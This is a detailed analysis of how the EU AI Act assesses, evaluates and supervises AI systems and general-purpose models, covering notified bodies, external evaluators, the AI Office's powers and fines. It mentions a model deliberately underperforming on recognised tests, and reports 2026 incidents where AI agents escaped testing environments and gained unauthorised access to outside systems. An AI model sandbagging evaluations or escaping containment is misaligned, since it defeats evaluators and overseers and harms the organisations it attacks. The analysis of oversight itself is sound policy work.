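The amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is also responsible for assessing such a system before sale if it is high-risk and Article 43 requires an outside assessment.

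The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can immediately withdraw the task from one that performs it badly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly, but presumably can't choose which one it gets. That could make the assessor more independent, since it would depend on the Commission for this work and have less reason to worry about losing a client.

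The new role applies mainly to biometric systems. The AI Office's responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own model does not extend to Annex I products such as medical devices, and most Annex III systems need no outside assessment. If a company that makes a large language model sold its own ranking tool based on that model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the company would still assess it alone before sale.

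It is less clear who assesses police systems. The amendment excludes certain systems that law enforcement authorities provide themselves, but not those they buy. If a company built face-search software for the police on its own general-purpose model, a market surveillance authority would act as the notified body under Article 43(1), but under Article 75(1e) the AI Office would be responsible and would entrust the assessment to a notified body. The amendment has no rule for this overlap. The Commission could avoid a dispute by entrusting the assessment to the national market surveillance authority, if that authority counts as a designated notified body here.

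### Whether enough notified bodies will be ready

Normally, only a conformity assessment body designated under the AI Act can carry out these assessments. National authorities designate these bodies and notify the Commission.

Notified bodies that already work under a product law in Section A may assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law without a separate designation. An authority must already have checked their compliance with certain requirements on independence and competence in Article 31 of the AI Act. They must still apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

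According to the recitals, the temporary power to assess AI lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in late January 2028. The requirements for the chest-scan software don't apply until 2 August 2028. On this reading, a notified body that had applied in time but was still waiting for a decision could lose its power about six months before manufacturers had to have their products assessed. But the article, which is the binding text, sets only a deadline for applying and no end date for the power, so a notified body with a pending application has a good argument that it may continue. A manufacturer planning a launch in August 2028 would still be wise to ask its notified body whether it has a designation.

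To speed up designation, the amendment lets a body submit a single application under the AI Act and the product law, where the product law provides for one. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

Each designation covers particular types of system, so the total number of designated bodies will be a poor guide to capacity. The chest-scan provider, for example, could not use a body designated only for toys. A new Annex XIV lists codes for the types of system. Medical devices have one code and remote biometric identification another, and further codes cover the technology, such as systems that process images or text.

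A shortage of assessors could also keep the ranking tool under self-assessment, even if internal control worked badly. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to the other areas of Annex III, including employment. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents or minimises risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity and resources.

None of the codes in Annex XIV concerns human oversight. A notified body must have staff who know the AI Act's technical requirements, including the human oversight requirements in Article 14, but it could be designated to assess medical image software without having tested how often radiologists notice a tumour that the software missed.

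## Outside evaluation of general-purpose AI models

Article 14 doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind a ranking tool. Testing human oversight of such a model would be hard anyway, since it has no particular overseers or decisions until somebody builds a product with it. For the most capable models, the AI Act instead requires developers to look for large-scale dangers and reduce them. A voluntary code adds evaluation by outside experts, but the developer chooses the experts and decides whether to release the model.

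### What Article 55 covers

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce the risks, but it doesn't require them to involve anyone outside the company. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate, which leaves the choice open.

A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Help with a sophisticated cyberattack could qualify if only the most advanced models can provide it. Biased hiring advice is harder to classify. It could spread widely if thousands of employers used tools built on one model, but much weaker models give biased advice too.

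The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Their statement appears on *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. They warn that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations could soon cover many models besides the most advanced ones, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will meet it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider updating the threshold or adding criteria based on what a model can do.

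The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply with Article 55. Every company that signs its safety and security chapter must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"

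Loss of control is the closest of these to human oversight. Oversight can fail because a recruiter doesn't notice that a score is wrong, but a model that escapes control might keep running even after somebody has noticed the problem and tried to stop it.

### From evaluation to release

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code goes through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and develops scenarios of how each could cause harm.
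2. It evaluates the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in its own assessment.
4. If they are not, it holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.
5. It sends the AI Office a "Model Report" that justifies its decision.

As under Article 9, the company sets its own limits on acceptable risk, but for the four listed risks it must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

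The AI Office must normally have the report by the time the model goes on sale, though it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. It doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released. Outside evaluators can't block a language model's release, whereas a notified body can refuse the certificate that a stadium's face-search system may need. If evaluators found that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, the company could still release it, but would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable and whether and how their findings had influenced the decision.

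### Who counts as an independent evaluator

With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 of the code requires the company to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. An evaluator is independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reaches its conclusions without the company's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect this independence.

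The code doesn't explain when a fee becomes financial dependence. A university team that receives €100,000 for one evaluation is probably independent. A testing firm that earns €3 million of its €5 million annual revenue from one developer would find it hard to publish a damaging result, even if its contract allowed it to. A percentage limit would have made the rule easier to apply, but few organisations can do this work, and a strict limit might exclude some of the best.

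Notified bodies also receive fees from the companies they assess, but a national authority has to designate them first. Evaluators of general-purpose models need no such designation, so the company judges their independence and competence itself and explains its choice in the Model Report. The AI Office held a workshop on these requirements and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

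To be competent, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience in testing models. They must also have proper information security and agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. The code's examples of suitable qualifications for a testing team include a relevant PhD, having developed a published and widely used test, and three years' work in the field. A person could meet these criteria for biological weapons and know little about cyberattacks, so a developer may need several evaluators for one model.

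### What evaluators get to see

The code requires "adequate access", which can go far beyond typing questions into a chatbot. As appropriate, evaluators should be able to see the model's written reasoning and internal calculations, and to test the version with the fewest safeguards. They need that version because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping, and somebody may find a way round the refusal.

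Evaluators should also receive relevant information about training data and earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering support. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. In practice, outside evaluators have often had only limited access, which makes it less convincing when they find no dangerous abilities. Three days of testing the public version, for example, would not provide strong evidence that a model had none.

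The company may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and train the model to handle them.

### Testing the exceptions on a new model

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. For it to apply, the company must not reasonably foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

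Suppose a developer wants to release a new model on 1 June 2027, and its previous model went through the full process in 2026. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk | Previous model | New model | Other differences | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | 61 | 60 | None | Not required |
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 71 | None | Required |
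| Manipulation | 74 | 74 | None | Not required |
| Loss of control | 66 | 66 | Can work unattended for days | Probably required |

The exception applies to each risk separately, so the developer can't use the weapons result to avoid outside testing for cyberattacks. Benchmarks are not enough because, as in the row on loss of control, the scores can be the same even though a model that works alone for days gives people fewer chances to notice a problem and stop it.

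This exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exception for every risk, because developers usually release a flagship when it can do more than their previous one.

The comparison can still mislead. If both models score 99 out of 100, the benchmark may be too easy to show that the new one is much more capable. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The code treats this as a form of deception that evaluations must guard against.

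A company could also abuse the allowance for minor increases. If it treated two points as minor and used each new model as the reference for the next, the fifth successor could score ten points higher than the only model that outsiders had tested. The code doesn't expressly forbid such a chain. The AI Office could object that the increase had become material, but only if it noticed the pattern across several reports. A model on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if no outsider tested it under these rules.

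The second exception applies if the company fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite "early search efforts". The code's example is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days. Adding 20 business days of testing brings the total to eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate a contract or act on the results. For a release on 1 June, the developer would have to open the call by early April at the latest, and a call opened in May would probably not count as early.

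Suppose two organisations answer the developer's call for outside evaluators, but one lacks secure facilities and the other is busy until August. The developer may go ahead in June without outside evaluation, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It might, for example, require a wider safety margin or limit access to the model at first.

The code sets no minimum fee for evaluators, so a company that offered too little could get no applicants and claim the exception. It would have to justify the claim in its Model Report, and the AI Office could ask to see the terms it offered. Under a stricter rule, a shortage of evaluators might have blocked a release, but developers would also have had more reason to help fund and train new evaluators.

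### Access after release

Outside evaluation can continue once a model is on the market. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on sale and, where available, to the model's reasoning. It must also give them access to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and publish its criteria for selecting evaluators.

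The company may not sue these evaluators or cut off their access in retaliation for critical findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days to fix a dangerous fault first. This right to publish makes it harder for a company to ignore a bad result. However, the research happens after release, when people may already be using the model to cause harm.

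### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 of the code concerns the company's own staff and directors. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- Oversight: a board committee, for example, supervises how the company manages risk.
- Ownership: executives such as the head of research manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Support and monitoring: an executive such as a chief risk officer supports and checks the risk management, but may not also run research or product development.
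- Assurance: somebody such as the head of internal audit reports to the board or another independent body on whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

The code accepts this arrangement among others, and smaller companies can use a simpler one. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines how to interpret Commitment 8. It focuses on how to divide the four responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. It also applies the principle of *effet utile*, that EU rules should have a practical effect. Under that principle, appointing a chief risk officer who cannot see the test results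 would not be enough.

Internal auditors can be independent of the research team, but they still depend on the company for their salaries. Outside evaluators should depend on neither the team nor the company. The two groups also examine different things. If managers shortened a cyberattack test from four weeks to one to meet a launch date, an internal auditor with access to emails and schedules could discover this and tell the board. An outside evaluator might never hear of it, but could run a separate four-week test and find an ability that the company had missed. The code requires external assurance of the company's risk management only "as appropriate", so outsiders may test a model without anyone from outside checking how the company uses the results.

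AI companies' auditing practices varied widely in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that one company's safety framework required regular independent security audits. At least two frameworks mentioned no internal or external audit function, and some companies had published no framework.

### What the public learns from system cards

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card that describes its abilities, test results and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all included outside evaluations in their pre-release risk assessments. But the code lets companies publish much less about these evaluations than they must tell the AI Office.

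| Information | Report to the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Explained | Not expressly required |
| Access and resources provided | Described | Not expressly required |
| Evaluators' own reports | Included if available, subject to confidentiality | Not expressly required |
| Test results | All relevant results, with sample outputs | High-level description |
| Influence on the decision to release | Explained | Not expressly required |

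Companies don't have to publish even the summary unless this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

A provider could therefore write in a system card that "external experts tested the model for cyber risks" and reveal little about how well they tested it. Another provider might report that two named organisations had 25 business days with a version of the model without safeguards, list their findings, and link to their reports. Only the second system card gives readers enough detail to judge the evaluation. Missing detail doesn't prove that the testing was poor, since the AI Office may have received a full account.

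The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) measures eight companies against the code's rules on evaluators and access. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it covers, which include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Four of the eight (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list of signatories, so the comparison doesn't show whether those four broke a commitment.

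### The code's legal weight

The code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code also creates no presumption of conformity, which for these models too can come only from harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any such standards by October 2026.

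The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would have made the code generally valid across the EU. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission can assess a code as adequate without an implementing act. A code is still an optional way for a company to meet the binding duty in Article 55.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

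Companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply by "other adequate means". The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps. Such a company could argue that thorough internal testing satisfies Article 55, because the article doesn't mention outside evaluators. But the comparison would show that the company hadn't used any, and the AI Office could ask why.

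Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A signatory may withdraw at any time, so a company that found outside evaluation too burdensome could leave the code. It would lose the simpler way to demonstrate compliance but would still have to comply with Article 55.

### The AI Office's powers and first cases

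The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to assess compliance when the information it has received is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The developer doesn't choose these experts, which removes the main weakness of evaluation under the code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

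The Commission first used these powers in August. It demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office's requests covered external evaluation, among other subjects (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

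The best-known requests concern incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

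The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. In early December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

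It is uncertain whether the Act covers such incidents, a question Euronews raised in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this excludes the incidents. The exemption should not apply if the company was already selling the model it tested, but it is a serious obstacle to enforcing the Act if the model was unreleased.

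Two arguments support covering unreleased models as well. First, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Second, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an attack on a real company has real effects. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it does not fit an accidental escape well.

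Better outside evaluation might not have prevented these incidents. Evaluators examine what a model can do, while containing it during a test depends on the company's own security. The code requires isolated test environments to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems. But it calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company is the first to judge whether its expertise is adequate.

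Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission still faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the rules fully. According to Uuk, the signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This would take more specialists, and the chairs of the code's safety chapter had already recommended in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people.

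The Model Report gives the AI Office a starting point for such checks, because it must contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could easily miss a rare problem. If 2% of a model's outputs in a test were dangerous, five samples would contain none of them about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and 200 samples would contain none about 2% of the time. The AI Office may ask for more samples, but it needs enough staff to read them.

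## Supervision once a system is in use

For most high-risk systems, the first outside check comes after sale, if at all. The ranking tool's provider, for example, signs its own declaration of conformity. After that, a public authority relies largely on the provider's monitoring, incident reports and complaints to learn whether recruiters really oversee the tool.

### What the provider has to monitor and report

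Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The provider sets out how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. A good plan for the ranking tool would track how often recruiters change a ranking and how many planted errors they catch, not just crashes and calls to customer support.

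The employer holds most of the useful data. Under Article 72 this data "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant", so a sensible provider would write data sharing into its sales contracts. The police system's provider may learn even less, and might never find out how often officers confirm a lookalike as a match, because its monitoring duty excludes the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities.

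Under the original Act, the Commission had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to let providers tailor their monitoring. If the Commission takes until that deadline, the guidance will arrive three months before the duties start for the ranking tool. Providers need some flexibility because hospitals and hiring departments produce very different data, but a provider could also use that flexibility to leave recruiters' behaviour out of its plan.

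Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. Providers usually have up to 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so discrimination by the ranking tool can qualify. The definition covers breaches that the tool led to "directly or indirectly", so a recruiter's approval of the rejection shouldn't excuse the provider from reporting it. Noticing the discrimination is harder, because each rejection may look reasonable until somebody compares hundreds of them.

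For medical devices such as the chest-scan software, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries and deaths. If a patient dies because a radiologist trusted the software and missed a tumour, the report would go through that system.

Authorities depend on companies to report incidents. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). That incident fell under the rules on models, but an authority is even less likely to hear about a quiet failure of oversight in a hiring department.

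### Who supervises whom

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did. National authorities keep four kinds of these systems:

- Annex I products, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
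- systems for the administration of justice
- certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves

The AI Office is also solely responsible for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, and these four exceptions don't apply to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises AI that EU institutions use.

| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
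|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Ranking tool built on the provider's own model | AI Office | National authority, unless the employer belongs to the provider's group |
| Police face search from a specialist company | National authority, often the one for data protection | The same authority |
| Chest-scan software | National authority for medical devices | National authority |

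The division in the second row is awkward for human oversight, which depends on both the tool's design and how the employer uses it. If recruiters approve everything, the national authority can examine their training and workload, but only the AI Office can decide whether the score display misled them. The national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into the provider. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, but it has no deadline for finishing the case.

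Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which also puts ChatGPT under the AI Office. An employer that turns ChatGPT into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the AI Office has sole responsibility for "the providers of those systems". Read literally, the text could make the AI Office responsible for checking how a small company in Lyon hires its staff. The legislators probably didn't intend that, but the text has no exception for it.

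### What a national authority can demand

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets it used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* adds that the authorities can monitor systems remotely and order corrections.

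An authority assessing oversight would usually learn more from the screens recruiters see, the instructions for use and any trial with planted errors than from source code. The code can show how the tool calculates a score, but not whether recruiters understand what the score means. Under Article 82, an authority can also require action when a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

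Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly exempted from the high-risk category. Suppose a provider has a program that condenses applications to five lines, and registers it as only preparatory. If the authority has sufficient reason to doubt this, it evaluates the program. If it finds the program high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the requirements by a set deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the program to avoid the rules.

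That leaves room for honest mistakes, but it also means a provider risks fairly little by claiming a doubtful exemption. The authority has to show why the provider chose the wrong classification before it can fine the provider for the misclassification itself. A sales brochure with the line "hire without reading a single CV" would help to show this.

### How the AI Office runs a case

New Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's procedure for the systems it supervises. The Office might, for example, receive complaints about a ranking tool whose provider also developed the underlying model.

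The AI Office can request information before it opens an investigation. A company may decline a "simple request", but it can be fined if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision. The AI Office can open an investigation once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and can order the company to keep relevant data and give access to the system.

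Its officials can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. For example, an inspector could ask the designers of the score display whether they had watched a recruiter use it. Where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the court checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary.

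The AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors, or borrow staff from national authorities with their agreement. To check compliance with Article 14, an auditor could run the trial that the provider had avoided, with working recruiters, a realistic workload and errors that the recruiters didn't know about. If the company turns out to have broken the rules, the AI Office can reclaim all the costs of the case from it.

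The company can try to end the case by offering commitments, such as a promise to hold back every rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. The AI Office can make that promise binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks the promise, the facts change materially, or the company supplied misleading information. This could help applicants sooner than a long legal dispute would. But the AI Office could close the case without deciding whether the old design broke the law, which would be less useful to someone the tool had already rejected.

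If there are no commitments, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it access to the file, except for confidential and internal documents. It can then issue a decision that establishes the breach, orders changes and imposes a fine. It must publish these decisions, as well as decisions on commitments, and name the company. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

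### Fines and periodic penalties

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for breaches of the rules on AI systems:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 14, 26 and 50 | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

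The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. The amendment extended the lower figure to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that sells a tool nobody can oversee, the maximum fine has therefore fallen from €15 million to €3 million.

Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a police force that ignores Article 26 may face no fine. Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments, is not on the list of duties with a €15 million maximum fine, so national law determines whether a national authority can fine a city council that skips the assessment. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them.

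The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty to make a company submit to an inspection, answer questions or carry out a decision. The daily limit is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" of the previous financial year. This presumably means 5% of an average day's turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, the limit would be €500,000 a day. If the limit were 5% of annual turnover, the same company could owe €182.5 million a day, which would hardly meet the provision's requirement that penalties be proportionate.

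### A rejected applicant complains

Suppose an employer rejects an applicant in Cologne in March 2028. The employer explains that its hiring tool ranked the applicant 312th of 400, and a former recruiter mentions that the reviewers approved every ranking. The tool's provider built it on another company's language model, so the national authority supervises both the provider and the employer.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. In Germany the complaint would go to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. It became the central complaints body for the AI Act on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The applicant doesn't have to prove discrimination. But Article 85 gives the applicant no right to a ruling on the rejection, because the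 authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work.

The authority would first check whether the exemption for older systems covers the tool. If it does, the case under Articles 14 and 26 probably ends there.

The authority could demand the instructions for use, the reviewers' training records, their workload and the tool's logs from the employer. It should also ask what happens to a recruiter who departs from the ranking. It could demand the assessment of oversight measures, any tests with recruiters and the results of monitoring at other customers from the provider. If the provider is in another member state, the Bundesnetzagentur can seek help there. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* explains that the agency is also Germany's only point of contact for the Commission and for counterpart authorities in other countries.

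Comparing the time the provider assumed for each application with the time the employer allowed helps show who is at fault. If the provider's instructions require three minutes and the recruiters had 18 seconds, the employer is mainly at fault. If the instructions are only to "review each score", the provider may also be at fault.

The logs may be less helpful than the applicant hopes. The employer has to keep them for only six months, so they could be deleted before a late complaint is made. Article 12 also lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. The police system must record when each search took place, which database it used, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The ranking tool's log must help identify risks and monitor the system, but the provider largely decides whether it records that a recruiter opened an application.

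Suppose the log covers 2,000 rejections:

| Log entry | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers changed none of the rejections | Nobody overrode the tool | Whether any rejection was wrong |
| Reviewers never opened 1,900 applications | They didn't read them in the tool | Whether they read copies elsewhere |
| A reviewer approved a rejection after four seconds | The final check was very quick | Whether the reviewer had read the application earlier |
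| An application was open for three minutes | There was time to read it | Whether anyone was reading |

The lack of overrides is more suspicious if the tool is often wrong. In the earlier example, 400 of 9,000 rejections (about 4.4%) were wrong. At that rate, reviewers who corrected only 30% of the errors would have changed about 27 of these 2,000 rejections, so zero changes would be strong evidence that they weren't checking. If the tool averaged only one error per 2,000 rejections, even reviewers who caught 70% of errors would have about a 50% chance of changing none.

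The authority therefore needs to estimate the error rate, which it can't do from the log alone. It could have experienced recruiters reread 200 of the rejected applications without seeing the scores. If they found nine that should have gone forward, there would probably be about 90 in the whole set, and the employer's reviewers would have missed all of them. The authority could also interview recruiters, who might say something no log would record, such as "we were told not to touch the ranking". EU rules on whistleblowers protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, which makes such a statement a little more likely.

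If the errors mainly affect women or people with foreign qualifications, Germany's equality body could request documents from the market surveillance authority under the amended Article 77. The authority must obtain them from the provider or employer where necessary. If the documents are not enough, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the tool.

The authority could order the employer to stop using the tool until reviewers have enough time, and order the provider to correct the design. It could also fine either of them. To get an interview or compensation, the applicant would have to bring a separate claim under discrimination or data protection law, where the authority's findings could be valuable evidence.

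### How ready the authorities are

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). As of 17 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and an authority to oversee notified bodies, 12 had made partial progress, and six had designated neither.

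Germany's law took effect the following month. But on 6 August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor and therefore no Danish route for complaints. According to Brinsa's *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026), the Commission's list of 7 September still showed several countries without an authority. The Commission can take legal action against a member state that fails to designate one.

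Ireland has spread supervision across some 15 authorities, as Euronews reported in 2025. In August 2026 it appointed the board of a national AI office to coordinate their work (*Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, The Irish Times). Germany has concentrated more of the work in one agency. The TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies, welcomes this in its statement *KI-MIG* but calls for the agency to build up its capacity quickly. Specialised authorities may know more about hospitals or banks, while a single agency is easier for an applicant to find.

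Staffing is also a concern at the AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Uuk cites a figure of about 40 for its AI safety unit in the autumn. These specialists mainly work on advanced models, so the office will need more people to supervise ranking tools and other systems. The amendment promises the office "adequate resources" but doesn't specify staff numbers or a budget.

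The AI Board, where member states coordinate enforcement, has recently put much of its effort into setting up supervision. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the Board's September meeting covered the safety of advanced models, the new transparency rules and cooperation on market surveillance. Members also discussed temporarily sending staff from national authorities to the European Data Protection Supervisor. In November, member states compared their experience with appointing authorities and tackling prohibited practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

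No authority can bring a case under Article 14 for inadequate oversight of a hiring tool until December 2027, and the exemption for older products will cover many of the tools in use then. Brinsa describes the September agenda as that of a regulator "already running a caseload". That may be fair for models, where the Commission has begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but it can't yet be true of Article 14.

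## Is self-assessment enough?

Self-assessment satisfies the law for the ranking tool, because Article 43 prescribes internal control for employment systems. Whether it also gives employers and applicants good reason to believe that recruiters can oversee the tool is a separate question. The case for adding an independent check has four premises:

1. Providers gain from finding themselves compliant.
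2. Documents alone do not show whether oversight works.
3. An outside assessor would find failures that the provider misses.
4. Finding those failures is worth the cost and the delay.

The EDPB and the EDPS supported the conclusion in their 2021 joint opinion on the original proposal. They wanted outside assessment to be the general rule for high-risk AI because nobody yet fully understood the risks. The TÜV-Verband also favours independent checks, though its members would earn fees from them. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, civil society groups and researchers also called for more checking of providers' claims.

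The legislators chose self-assessment for most of Annex III anyway. In *Recital 125*, which the European Commission reproduces online, they accept that complex high-risk systems call for an adequate procedure involving notified bodies. But they limit its use "at least in an initial phase", citing certifiers' current experience in product safety and the different nature of the risks. Outside regulated products, the recital therefore makes self-assessment by providers the general rule, with biometrics the only exception.

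This is a reasonable concern. Someone who has spent a career testing lifts may not know how to test whether a recruiter can spot a discriminatory score. But even if outside certifiers weren't ready, that doesn't show that providers assess themselves well. The same concern applies to biometrics, where a wrong match can also violate fundamental rights. Legislators presumably thought the danger there was serious enough to use certifiers despite their inexperience.

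### The provider's incentive

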